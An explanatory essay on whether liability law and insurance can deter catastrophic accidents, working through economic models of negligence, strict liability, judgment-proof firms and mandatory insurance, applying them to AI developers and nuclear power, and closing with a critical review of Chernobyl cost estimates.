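# Can liability insurance and product liability law reduce catastrophic risks from advanced technology?

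## How liability and insurance are supposed to prevent accidents

Liability law makes people and firms pay for harm they wrongfully do to others. Under liability insurance, an insurer takes over those payments in exchange for a regular fee. Most people see both as ways to compensate victims, but economists who study accidents are more interested in how they can prevent harm. A firm that expects to pay for the accidents it causes has a reason to prevent them, and an insurer that expects to pay in the firm's place has a reason to charge it more if it is careless. This theory was developed for car crashes, fires and exploding water heaters. Whether it also applies to nuclear reactors or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where one accident could cost more than any firm or insurer can pay, is disputed, and hard to judge without knowing how it works for smaller losses.

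### Harm to strangers

Most, but not all, of the costs of running a business appear in its accounts. If a warehouse storing solvents burns and the fire spreads to the houses next door, the neighbours bear a loss that the owner had no financial reason to consider when deciding how much to spend on sprinklers. Economists call this an external cost, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision.

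Some of the risks a firm creates are not external in this sense. In *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, the economist Martin Katzman (1987) pointed out that workers demand higher wages for dangerous jobs and that consumers may pay more for a safer tool, so the employer and the toolmaker bear the cost of those risks without anyone going to court. A third party, meaning someone harmed who neither made, sold nor bought the product, cannot influence the firm through wages or prices. People who drink contaminated water may not know it, and even if they did, thousands of them could hardly each negotiate with the polluter.

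Tort law lets a person who suffers wrongful harm sue whoever caused it for money, even if the two have no contract. The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as its purposes. Deterrence is arguably the only one that justifies the expense. Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply. Shavell argues that if lawsuits made nobody more careful, society would do better to drop them and rely on insurance.

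Governments can also write safety rules in advance or tax the risky activity. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, said that lawsuits suit cases where a driver hits a pedestrian, while exhaust fumes, which slightly harm a great many people, call for something like a tax. He likes lawsuits for new technology because the government doesn't need to know which precautions work; the firm, which usually knows more, has to find out.

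### Fault, strict liability and defective products

The usual basis of liability is negligence, under which the injurer pays only for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who kills someone while looking at a phone is negligent. Firms owe this care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, as an article on AI developers in Lawfare, a US legal publication, explains.

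The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand. He wrote in 1947 that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of the loss times its size *L*, or *B* < *PL*. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, doubts that courts do this calculation. He thinks they weigh risk against cost roughly, mostly out of a sense of fairness, and reach results consistent with using something like the formula.

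Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two classic cases, rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. American law reserves the rule for wild animals and for activities that remain unusually dangerous even with reasonable care, but it follows this criterion only loosely in practice. Shavell notes that an animal escaping from an American zoo would probably trigger strict liability while a car hitting a pedestrian falls under negligence, though France and Germany apply strict liability to the car as well.

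Makers and sellers also face product liability, which covers injuries to buyers and third parties alike. The victim has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury, but generally not, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the seller was careless. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of US law, sorts defects into three kinds:

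- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as one brake hose in a million that leaves the factory with a crack.
- A design defect affects every unit. The foreseeable risk was one that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, as with a water heater that lacks a pressure valve.
- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings, say on a solvent whose vapour ignites at room temperature.

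Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where it applies even if the maker took all possible care. For design and warning defects, courts ask what a reasonable maker would have done, which is close to the negligence test. A product with no defect can still hurt people. Open Casebook, a free online law text, gives the case of Thomas Jenner, who drove into a bike shop in a car that, as far as anyone knew, was working properly. Courts are still working out how these categories of defect apply to AI systems.

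### A $10,000 precaution

Suppose that a fire at the solvent warehouse would do $1 million of damage to the neighbours' houses, and that the chance of a fire is 3% a year. A sprinkler system costing $10,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The neighbours can do nothing to protect themselves, and the firm has enough money to pay for the damage. The sprinklers would reduce expected harm (the probability of a fire times the damage) from $30,000 to $10,000 a year. That saving is twice what the sprinklers cost, so the firm ought to install them. Whether it does depends on which of these costs it has to pay.

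| Yearly cost | Without sprinklers | With sprinklers |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers plus expected harm, whoever bears them | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to the firm with no liability | $0 | $10,000 |
| Cost to the firm under strict liability | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost to the firm under negligence | $30,000 | $10,000 |

With no liability, the firm saves the $10,000 that sprinklers would cost and its neighbours bear the risk. Under strict liability, the firm's costs are the same as society's, so it makes the choice that is best for everyone. Under negligence, a court applying Hand's formula would find a warehouse without sprinklers negligent, because the $10,000 burden is smaller than the $20,000 of expected harm avoided. The firm therefore installs them and owes nothing for the fires that still happen. Even if a negligent firm had to pay only for the fires that sprinklers would have stopped,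 its expected bill would be $20,000, twice the cost of the sprinklers.

Neither rule gives the firm a reason to take every possible precaution. A second system costing $8,000 that cut the risk from 1% to 0.5% would save only $5,000 in expected harm, so on this theory the firm should leave it out. The goal is to minimize the combined cost of precautions and damage, which usually means accepting some fires that could have been prevented.

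Under strict liability, a court needs to know only how much harm the fire did, while under negligence it also needs to know what sprinklers cost and how well they work. A firm therefore has no legal reason under negligence to take a precaution that the court won't think to consider. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the mirror, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards. Courts presumably overlook more precautions when the technology is unfamiliar.

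A second difference, worked out in Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), is how much of the activity firms undertake. Suppose the firm can open more warehouses like the first. Each needs $10,000 of sprinklers and adds $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth opening only if it earns more than $20,000 before those costs. A strictly liable firm pays both sums, so it opens only the warehouses that earn more than that. Under negligence it pays only for the sprinklers, so it will open a warehouse that earns $12,000 even though the neighbours bear an expected loss of $10,000. The difference matters more when an activity remains very dangerous after every reasonable precaution. Shavell counts research and development among the things that a standard of care can hardly cover. A judge can rule that the warehouse needed sprinklers, but can't easily rule that its owner should have invented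 a better extinguisher.

### Setting the damages

All of this assumes that the court orders the firm to pay the right amount. Compensatory damages cover the harm the victim suffered, which is $1 million in the example. They give the firm the right incentive only if victims always sue successfully. If victims can trace the fire to the warehouse only one time in three, the sprinklers save the firm about $6,700 a year in expected damages, which is less than they cost. Tripling the award would bring the saving back to $20,000. Shavell shows that, in general, damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay.

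Punitive damages, money awarded beyond compensation to punish or deter, could in principle make up the difference, but American courts mostly don't use them that way. Courts require malice or recklessness, as Weil explained on AXRP. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), according to the legal website Justia, that the sum must be reasonable and proportionate to the harm. A firm that was merely careless, and rarely caught, would usually escape punitive damages. They matter much less outside the United States.

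### What an insurer adds

A strictly liable firm with sprinklers still faces a 1% chance each year of a $1 million bill. Most owners would rather pay a known sum. In exchange for a yearly premium, an insurer covers the damages above a deductible (the first part of each loss, which the firm pays itself) and up to a policy limit (the most the insurer will pay). If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, full cover for this firm costs $10,000 a year. Real premiums are higher because they also cover the insurer's expenses and profit.

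Shavell reports that insurers paid over 90% of the money American tort victims received in 1990. So most injurers pay for accidents through premiums, and liability gives them a reason to be careful only to the extent that their premiums depend on how careful they are. If an insurer can see whether a firm's warehouse has sprinklers, it can charge $30,000 without them and $10,000 with them. This risk-based pricing gives the firm the same $20,000 incentive to take care as a direct threat of damages would.

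Problems arise when the insurer cannot see how careful a firm is, for instance in how its staff handle the solvents on a busy day. Suppose $10,000 of training would have the same effect as the sprinklers, but the insurer cannot tell which firms have trained their staff properly. A fully insured firm then pays $30,000 whether or not it trains its staff, so it skips the training. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else bears the loss. Worry about moral hazard helped delay liability insurance for decades in many countries, and the Soviet Union banned such insurance outright.

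The insurer's main remedy is to leave part of the loss with the firm, but that part has to be large. Training lowers the chance of a $1 million fire by two percentage points, so with a $50,000 deductible it saves the firm only $1,000 on average, far less than its $10,000 cost. The firm would have to bear at least $500,000 of the loss for training to be worthwhile. A policy limit can have the same effect. If the policy covers only $400,000, the firm stands to lose $600,000, and training is worth $12,000 to it. The insurer can charge $4,000 once it sees that customers with this policy have fires 1% of the time. The firm is then careful, but it is still exposed to a large loss, which is what it wanted to avoid.

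Insurers can also inspect, require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, or raise premiums after a claim. Katzman considered fire insurance closest to the ideal because fire insurers research safety, inspect buildings and reward good records. He thought fire losses would "undoubtedly be greater" without these practices, but gave no figures.

The problem is smaller under negligence, at least in theory. A firm with sprinklers is not liable, so it needs insurance only against lapses by its staff and mistakes by the court. A policy for a firm without sprinklers would cost $30,000, three times the price of installing them.

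Shavell uses a model in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) to argue that moral hazard does not make liability insurance a bad idea, even though insured firms take less care. His reasoning is that firms buy insurance only if it makes them better off, and that victims are fully compensated whether or not the firm is insured. The claim about victims fails when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay.

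### Why insurance cannot stand alone

A liability policy pays what the policyholder legally owes, so its premium reflects a firm's risk only if the firm can be held liable. If a statute exempted the warehouse from liability, the insurer would owe the neighbours nothing after a fire, with or without sprinklers. The fair premium would be zero in both cases, so making the policy compulsory would not create a discount for sprinklers. Weil and Arnold (2025) raised this objection in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, which leaned towards requiring insurance instead of relying on lawsuits. They add that gaps in the law, statutory safe harbours, federal law that overrides state law, or under-enforcement could each break the link between premium and risk.

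Other kinds of insurance do not solve this problem. The firm's own fire policy gives it some reason to protect its building, but none to protect the houses next door. The neighbours' household policies will compensate them, but the firm does not pay those premiums. A legislature could require the firm to buy cover that pays the neighbours after any fire, regardless of fault, but this would work only because it amounts to strict liability.

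### Five conditions

Liability and insurance therefore prevent accidents only if several conditions hold at once. Katzman listed seven for toxic waste, including that courts respect insurance contracts. For dangerous technology in general, five conditions seem to matter most, and the evidence on reactors, ordinary firms and AI developers should be checked against them.

1. The victim can identify the injurer, and a court will hold it liable. Courts traditionally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If several firms sell the same harmful drug and nobody can tell whose pills a patient took, Shavell observes, a firm with 20% of the market escapes every time.
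2. The damages match the harm. If they are too low, the firm takes too little care; if they are too high, it may take too much or give up a useful activity. Deaths are a known weak spot. Weil told AXRP that American awards leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it.
3. The injurer or its insurer can pay. A firm has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that lies beyond its assets and its cover.
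4. The premium follows the risk. The insurer has to be able to tell careful firms from careless ones, and past claims are little help when accidents are rare. Katzman noted that for chemical disasters even good records would describe outdated safety technology.
5. The person who decides about precautions responds to the price. Managers pay little attention to unlikely events, Katzman warned, and may have changed jobs before anyone could reward them for preventing one. His reply was that insurance forces firms to justify their decisions about risk to an outsider. A premium also turns a remote disaster into a bill that arrives every year, though the bill encourages care only if it is smaller for the careful.

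## What economic models predict when harm exceeds the injurer's wealth

The warehouse owner in the sprinkler example could pay for the fire, but the owner of a reactor or a chemical plant may be unable to pay for its worst accident, and a company cannot lose more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Even a very large company can be judgment-proof if the harm is larger still. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, just because it stands to lose only the $100 million.

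### The smaller of harm and assets

In Shavell's model, an injurer decides how much to spend on care, written *x*. Spending more lowers the yearly probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), though each further dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under strict liability the injurer owes the whole of *h*, but it can hand over only its assets, *y*. It therefore minimizes a different sum, which Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes as

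*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the injurer owns at least as much as the harm, the two sums are identical and it takes the right amount of care. If it owns less, it takes too little, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a technology that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. A precaution costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000, a reduction of 0.0005. Society gains 0.0005 × $500 billion, or $250 million a year, which is five times the cost. The firm would lose only $10 billion in the accident, so it gains just 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million a year, and does not take the precaution.

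The precaution starts to pay for itself when the firm stands to lose $100 billion ($50 million ÷ 0.0005), so the firm does not need to be able to pay for the whole disaster. A fifth of the harm is enough here because the precaution is cheap relative to the risk it removes. If an equally effective precaution cost $200 million a year, the firm would have to stand to lose $400 billion. Larger awards do not help, because the firm would still lose only $10 billion if a court ordered it to pay $5 trillion.

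The firm also has too much incentive to run the technology at all. Even with the precaution, the technology costs society $300 million a year in care and expected harm, so it is worth running only if it earns more than that. Without the precaution, the firm expects to pay $10 million a year in damages, so it will run the technology for any earnings above that.

A firm's owners can have more or less at stake than the firm's current wealth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), a survey by an employee of an AI insurance company, describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also lose their future profits if the firm goes bankrupt. If those profits were worth another $40 billion, the precaution would be worth $25 million a year to the example firm's owners, still only half its cost. Owners who expect a government rescue have less to lose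 from bankruptcy, so the precaution is worth less to them.

Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and thinks other problems matter more. That seems right for accidents costing a few billion dollars, but it is less clear for a $500 billion accident, partly because the disaster itself could make the company's market value collapse just when it has to pay.

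### Mandatory insurance, with and without a view of the precaution

A firm in this position has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the premium equalled the insurer's expected payout, full cover would cost $500 million a year, and 98% of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that an injurer that cares only about average returns buys no cover, and that a risk-averse injurer buys it only if its assets exceed a certain level. This weak incentive to insure is the usual economic argument for mandatory insurance, a legal duty to hold liability cover of a set size before carrying on an activity.

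If the law requires the example firm to buy insurance for the full $500 billion, and an insurer is able to sell it, the result depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precaution.

| Yearly cost of care plus expected harm, damages or premium | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $500 million | $300 million |
| Firm with no insurance | $10 million | $55 million |
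| Fully insured firm, insurer can observe the precaution | $500 million | $300 million |
| Fully insured firm, insurer cannot observe it | $500 million | $550 million |

If the insurer can observe the precaution, it halves the premium for a firm that takes it. The firm then saves $250 million by spending $50 million. Society faces the same cost and benefit, so the firm's limited wealth no longer distorts its decision. The moral hazard from the warehouse's staff training returns when the insurer cannot observe the precaution. Spending the $50 million would not lower the firm's premium, so the firm skips the precaution and the insurer charges the full $500 million.

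When the insurer cannot observe the firm's precautions, mandatory insurance can leave the public less safe than no insurance at all. Suppose the precaution cost only $4 million a year. The uninsured firm would take it, because it protects $10 billion of the firm's own money and is worth $5 million a year. Once fully insured, the firm has none of its own money at risk and drops the precaution. Shavell gives the example of a utility worth $200 million that the law requires to hold a $1 billion policy. The utility might skip extra safety inspections or better staff training if these do not affect its premium, though it might well have paid for them with its own $200 million at risk.

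Insurance that covers only part of the disaster reduces the firm's incentive to be careful by less than this. Suppose the firm has to buy $90 billion of cover from an insurer that cannot observe its care. A $500 billion accident would still bankrupt the firm, so it keeps nearly all of its original incentive. The small reduction occurs because the firm has already paid a $90 million premium and so has $9.91 billion at risk instead of $10 billion. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard, and here it lowers the value of the precaution from $5 million to about $4.96 million. The policy reduces the incentive to prevent smaller accidents much more, because the insurer would pay the full cost of a $5 billion accident that the firm would otherwise have paid for itself.

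If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, the same $90 billion of cover is roughly enough to make the $50 million precaution worthwhile, because the cover and the firm's own assets total $100 billion. However, insurers may not be able to provide that much cover. Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, calculate that a 0.3% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident justifies a yearly premium of $60 million, but the insurer needs to have the $20 billion available from the first year.

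Even an insurer that cannot observe how much care a firm takes improves the firm's decision about whether to run the technology. A $500 million premium will close down a technology that earns $200 million a year, and society is better off. But the same premium also closes down a technology that earns $400 million a year, which would be worth running with the precaution in place. The firm cannot prove to the insurer that it would take the precaution.

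A legislature could instead require firms to own a minimum amount of assets. The firm's own money would then be at risk, so the requirement would not make it careless, as insurance can. Shavell finds that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, but that either can be better if they cannot. An asset requirement can also exclude careful firms. For example, a $100 billion minimum would shut out a careful firm that could easily pay for its expected harm of $250 million a year. Courts can also make a parent company or a lender liable, which reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets to lose and can control what the firm does.

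### Negligence when the firm cannot pay

So far the firm has been strictly liable. Shavell shows that negligence gives some judgment-proof injurers a stronger reason to be careful.

Suppose the court regards the precaution as reasonable care, so that a firm spending $50 million a year on it avoids all liability. Without the precaution, the firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its assets. For the example firm, with $10 billion in assets, that is an expected loss of $10 million, so it still skips the precaution. But a firm would now break even on the precaution with $50 billion in assets, half the figure under strict liability, because the precaution removes all of the firm's expected payment under negligence and only half of it under strict liability.

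This advantage depends on which accidents a negligent firm must pay for. If courts hold it liable only for accidents that the precaution would have prevented, a firm that skips the precaution faces a 1 in 2,000 chance of liability, and the break-even returns to $100 billion. The advantage may also depend on whether care takes effort or money. Shavell treats care as effort. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that if care costs money, a judgment-proof injurer takes more of it under strict liability than under negligence.

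A firm that might go bankrupt in effect gets a discount on precautions, because if the accident happens anyway, the money it spent on them would otherwise have gone to the victims. Trout credits this point to the economist Randolph Beard and agrees with Shavell that the discount matters little when accidents are improbable. In the example, the discount on the $50 million is $25,000 a year, which lowers the strict-liability break-even from $100 billion to $99.95 billion.

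Negligence also has the same weaknesses here as it does for solvent firms. A firm that takes the precaution pays nothing for the $250 million of expected harm that remains each year. That is a large drawback for a rule that only somewhat lowers the wealth at which a firm finds the precaution worthwhile. A firm with $10 billion does not take it under either rule.

### Liability or safety regulation

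A regulator could instead order the firm to take the precaution. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) proposes four criteria for choosing between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when the firm understands its technology better than the government does, which is why Weil favours it for new technology. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan added that a court judges later than a regulator, after an accident has revealed something about the system. Weil conceded that even the leading AI companies do not really know how to build safe systems. The argument for liability therefore depends more on who is better placed to find out how than on what firms know now. But a judgment-proof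 firm has little reason to find out or to use what it learns.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a firm cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, and the advantage grows with the size of the possible disaster. Under liability, the example firm would bear only 2% of the expected harm. An order to install the precaution works equally well on a firm with $10 billion and a firm with $10 million, provided that someone checks compliance.

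An injurer's chance of escaping a lawsuit varies with the technology. When a plant explodes, its owner is easy to identify. Weil thinks harm from AI is more like a car crash than exhaust fumes, because a specific system will usually have harmed specific people. Trout is more doubtful about harm that emerges from many AI systems interacting, because victims would struggle to show which developer caused it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan complain in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists have treated escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay as the same problem. The two need different remedies, because larger awards can make up for lawsuits that fail but not for a firm that cannot pay.

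Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation for ordinary accidents, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to visit every firm every year. That advantage shrinks when only a few firms run a dangerous technology and each precaution is very valuable. In the example, society gains $200 million a year after paying for the precaution, enough to cover the cost of many inspectors.

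For catastrophic technology, ability to pay clearly favours regulation and administrative cost probably does too, but knowledge favours liability where the technology is new. In the 1983 working-paper version, Shavell similarly concluded that the state should directly constrain, in important ways, activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Under regulation alone, however, a firm that follows every rule pays nothing for the harm it is expected to cause, so it may run a technology that is not worth the risk. In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, neither system alone produces the right amount of care, because regulators have imperfect information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either one.

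### When having the money is not enough

In the model, a firm that could pay for all the harm would take the right amount of care. This follows from assuming that somebody will sue, that the firm knows the probabilities of accidents, that it weighs them as its owners would over the long run, and that a precaution costs the firm no more than it costs society. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for the worst accidents.

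A firm that causes human extinction will never pay damages, whatever its assets, because nobody will be left to sue it. On the AXRP podcast, Weil imagined a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion, an expected gain of $50 billion, and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs of a rule. At that value, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of them comes to $80 billion. The expected harm therefore exceeds the developer's expected gain, even without counting future generations. The developer's own staff would also die, which is some deterrent, but Weil thinks it is orders of magnitude too small.

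Mandatory insurance does not fix this directly, because an insurer will never receive a claim for extinction or for a disaster that destroys the courts, so it has no financial reason to charge for either risk. Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages after a near miss, an accident that did limited harm but could easily have become a catastrophe. Insurance could cover those damages, if the law allows it.

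**Disbelief.** A firm responds to the risk it believes it faces, which may differ from the actual risk. Suppose the developer thinks the $500 billion accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and that the precaution would halve that chance. Even if it could pay the entire $500 billion, it would value the precaution at only $2.5 million a year. If it believes there is no risk, it will spend nothing on precautions, however large its liability. Weil gave the example of Meta, where Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, did not really believe in existential risk from AI.

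Mandatory insurance has an advantage here that is unrelated to wealth, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. If the insurer thinks the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 and can see whether the developer takes the precaution, a developer that believes there is no risk still saves $250 million by taking it. Voluntary insurance would not have this effect, since a developer that sees no risk has no reason to buy it.

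The reply assumes that insurers make better estimates. Trout argues that they do for rare disasters, which people often treat as impossible. Insurers work from statistical models, surviving insurers have learned to charge more for uncertain risks, and regulators test whether insurers could withstand extreme losses. These are reasonable grounds to expect insurers to be more cautious than enthusiastic founders, but they are weaker for a technology without a record of accidents. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5% confidence, which allows a 1 in 200 chance of failure each year. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is five times rarer, so an insurer could arguably pass that test without holding enough money to pay for the accident.

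Competition between insurers makes underpricing worse, because the developer will probably buy from whoever quotes the lowest premium, which may be the insurer that underestimates the risk most. The premium will also be wrong if the developer and every insurer honestly make the same mistake about the risk. Weil accepts this. He thinks no policy short of a ban can be expected to prevent a disaster from an activity that looked safe given everything anyone could have known.

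**Short horizons.** Katzman's worry that managers may change jobs too soon is most serious for the rarest accidents. Trout quotes John Downer's book on catastrophic technologies, which observes that managers also answer for quarterly earnings. Suppose a manager of the example firm expects to stay four years. Skipping the precaution saves $200 million over that time, and the chance that no accident happens before the manager leaves is 99.6%, whether or not the firm has another $490 billion.

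A premium that depends on care helps here because the $250 million difference appears in this year's accounts. Criminal penalties, which Shavell mentions as a costly last resort, could threaten managers personally and might still apply after they have left. But insurers also employ people with short horizons. An underwriter, who decides which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, may earn more by selling cheap policies and leaving the claims to a successor. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, an underwriter who underpriced this policy for 40 years would have about a 96% chance of never seeing a claim. Trout thinks insurance regulation limits this temptation fairly well, though capital rules can hardly correct a premium that nobody knows is too low.

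In a race for customers, a precaution can cost a firm far more than it costs society. Suppose the $50 million precaution also delays the product, so that $400 million of yearly profit goes to a competitor. The precaution then costs the firm $450 million. It still costs society only about $50 million, because the competitor gains the profit the firm loses, and customers lose little if the competitor's product is equally good. Even if the firm is fully insured and its insurer observes precautions perfectly, the precaution lowers its premium by only $250 million, so the firm skips it.

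Fear of bankruptcy can also lead a firm to take less care. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from an accident takes even less care than its limited assets would predict. Trout sees several other pressures on AI companies to take less care, including that competitors can copy their safety research and that one company's disaster could ruin the reputation of all of them.

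He accepts that premiums that only match the risk do not change a race between firms, because each firm faces the same trade-off as before. An insurer can do more by refusing to cover a firm that skips the precaution. The insurer has no stake in which of its customers wins, and if the law requires cover, no firm can gain a lead by skipping the precaution. The insurer then acts much like a regulator, but the arrangement lasts only as long as no rival insurer drops the condition to win customers.

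## What Chernobyl cost, who paid, and what liability could have changed

Estimates of the Chernobyl disaster's cost run as high as $700 billion, more than the imaginary $500 billion accident in these examples. Chernobyl is also a hard case for the theory because the state that owned the reactor had left known dangers in place, even though it was far richer than most firms and ended up paying for much of the damage.

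Chernobyl's fourth reactor, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could supply emergency power until the diesel generators started. *Radioactive Contamination and Social Consequences Caused by the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (Imanaka and Kawano, 2009) describes what went wrong. The reactor's power fell almost to zero during the preparations. To raise it again, the operators pulled out nearly all the control rods, which hold back the nuclear reaction. This exposed two design flaws. Extra steam in the core sped up the reaction, and with almost all the rods out, the emergency shutdown raised the power for several seconds. The reactor exploded when the operators pressed the shutdown button.

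The graphite in the core burned for more than ten days. The law professor Linda Malone points out in *The Chernobyl Accident* that the building had no containment structure to hold in the radioactive material. The authorities moved 116,000 people out of the surrounding area within two weeks, and the total reached about 350,000 over the following years.

### How the total reaches $700 billion

Samet and Seo (2016), in *The Financial Costs of the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Disaster*, reviewed 20 reports for the environmental organisation Green Cross Switzerland. They found no total that covered every affected country for the 30 years after the disaster, so they built one from national figures.

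1. Belarus put its losses for 1986–2015 at $235 billion.
2. Ukraine put its losses for the first 25 years at $198 billion. Scaling that up to 30 years gives about $240 billion.
3. Samet and Seo counted about 10 million people as exposed in a broad sense, roughly a third of them in each of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. They had no comparable figure for Russia, so they tripled one of the other two. Three times $235 billion is $705 billion, and three times $240 billion is $720 billion.

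They call the result uncertain, and each step has problems. The Belarusian figure is a projection from 1996, when two-thirds of the period it covers was still to come. Seven of the reports repeat it, one as late as 2011, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Belarus expected to spend $191.7 billion of the total on the aftermath, or about $6.4 billion a year. Its recorded spending from 1991 to 2003 was about $13 billion, or $1 billion a year. A poor country may well have spent less than the damage called for, but nobody seems to have revised the projection.

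Scaling up the Ukrainian figure probably counts some losses twice, because about $164 billion of it appears to be indirect loss that Ukraine had already calculated up to 2015. If only the remaining $34 billion needs scaling, the 30-year total is about $205 billion. Samet and Seo list a Ukrainian agency's 30-year projection of $201 billion in an appendix.

The assumption about Russia is the weakest. Russia's recorded spending from 1992 to 1998 was $3.8 billion. It has a larger area of lightly contaminated land than either neighbour, but only about 2,400 square kilometres of heavily contaminated land, against 6,400 in Belarus. The Belarusian and Ukrainian totals are similar, but they measure different things, so they don't suggest that Russia's would be similar too. Over 80% of the Belarusian figure is spending on the aftermath, while over 80% of the Ukrainian figure is indirect loss, mostly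 from unused land and electricity that was not generated.

Two other figures often appear beside these. Ukraine's national reports put direct Soviet losses and expenses at $12.6 billion for 1986–89. *Root Causes and Impacts of Severe Accidents at Large Nuclear Power Plants* (Högberg 2013) gives $250–500 billion for the first 25 years, but Samet and Seo could find no source or method for that range.

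| Figure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| $12.6 billion, Soviet Union, 1986–89 | Roughly what the state recorded as direct losses and spending in the first four years | Lost land use, later illness, losses abroad |
| $198 billion, Ukraine, first 25 years | That the government thought indirect losses far exceeded the physical damage | How much of the loss came from the accident and how much from later policy |
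| $235 billion, Belarus, 1986–2015 | The burden Belarus expected in 1996 | What Belarus went on to spend or lose |
| $250–500 billion, Högberg, first 25 years | Little without a source | Which countries and losses it covers |
| About $700 billion, Samet and Seo, 30 years | The total if Russia lost as much as its neighbours | Whether Russia did |

### Why the figures differ so much

The largest gap is between direct and indirect losses. Direct losses include the wrecked reactor, the clean-up and the immediate injuries. Indirect losses are later consequences, such as closed farms, lost jobs and years of depression. Ukraine's $164 billion of indirect loss consists of $68 billion for land, water and forests that nobody could use, $28 billion for electricity the country did not generate, and $67 billion for a moratorium on new reactors.

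The moratorium was a political decision. *The shadow of Chornobyl*, an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW, records that Ukraine's parliament halted the expansion of three other nuclear plants in 1991 and that work resumed two years later. The accident presumably caused that decision, but $67 billion seems a lot for a two-year delay, since Ukraine's entire national product in 1997 was $48 billion.

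Dollar estimates of Chernobyl's cost depend on the exchange rate used. In the late 1980s the Soviet government set the official rate at about 0.64 roubles to the dollar, but people could not freely trade at it. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, later said that the state had spent 18 billion roubles in 1986 on containing the disaster. That is $28 billion at the official rate, but $9 billion if a dollar was really worth two roubles. For Russian spending in 1992–95, Samet and Seo used an average of 2,463 roubles to the dollar, which undervalues what Russia spent early in that period, before inflation destroyed most of the rouble's value. Exchange rates may also explain why the World Bank put Belarus's spending on the aftermath at $2.4 billion for 1991–2001, while the government's own figure, which covers only two more years, was over $13 billion.

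Most of the larger figures come from governments that did not publish their methods. Samet and Seo traced one early estimate of $15 billion to the conference proceedings it cited and found no discussion of costs there. Two Belarusian accounts give the same total of $235 billion but divide it differently. A 1996 paper lists $1.9 billion for damage to people's health, while the 2011 national report lists $93.3 billion for public health. The 1996 entries for health, resettlement and "social protection" add up to $92.9 billion, so the later report probably grouped them under "public health". If so, Samet and Seo were wrong to treat the $93 billion as a health cost, and there is much less support for their conclusion that health makes up the largest part of the indirect losses.

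Pensions, allowances and other social protection benefits account for $86 billion of the Belarusian total. Economists call such payments transfers, because they move money from taxpayers to recipients without making society as a whole poorer. The real cost is the recipient's illness or lost home, and adding the pension counts the same harm twice. Samet and Seo make this point, but their $700 billion figure still includes the payments.

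Ukraine's Chernobyl benefits are a poor measure of harm because they often went to people who had not been harmed. According to OSW, many officials visited the contaminated zone for a few hours to qualify, nobody could ever verify the early lists of beneficiaries, and children born decades later inherited beneficiary status. By 2016 Ukraine recognised 1.95 million people as affected, including 201,000 former rescue workers.

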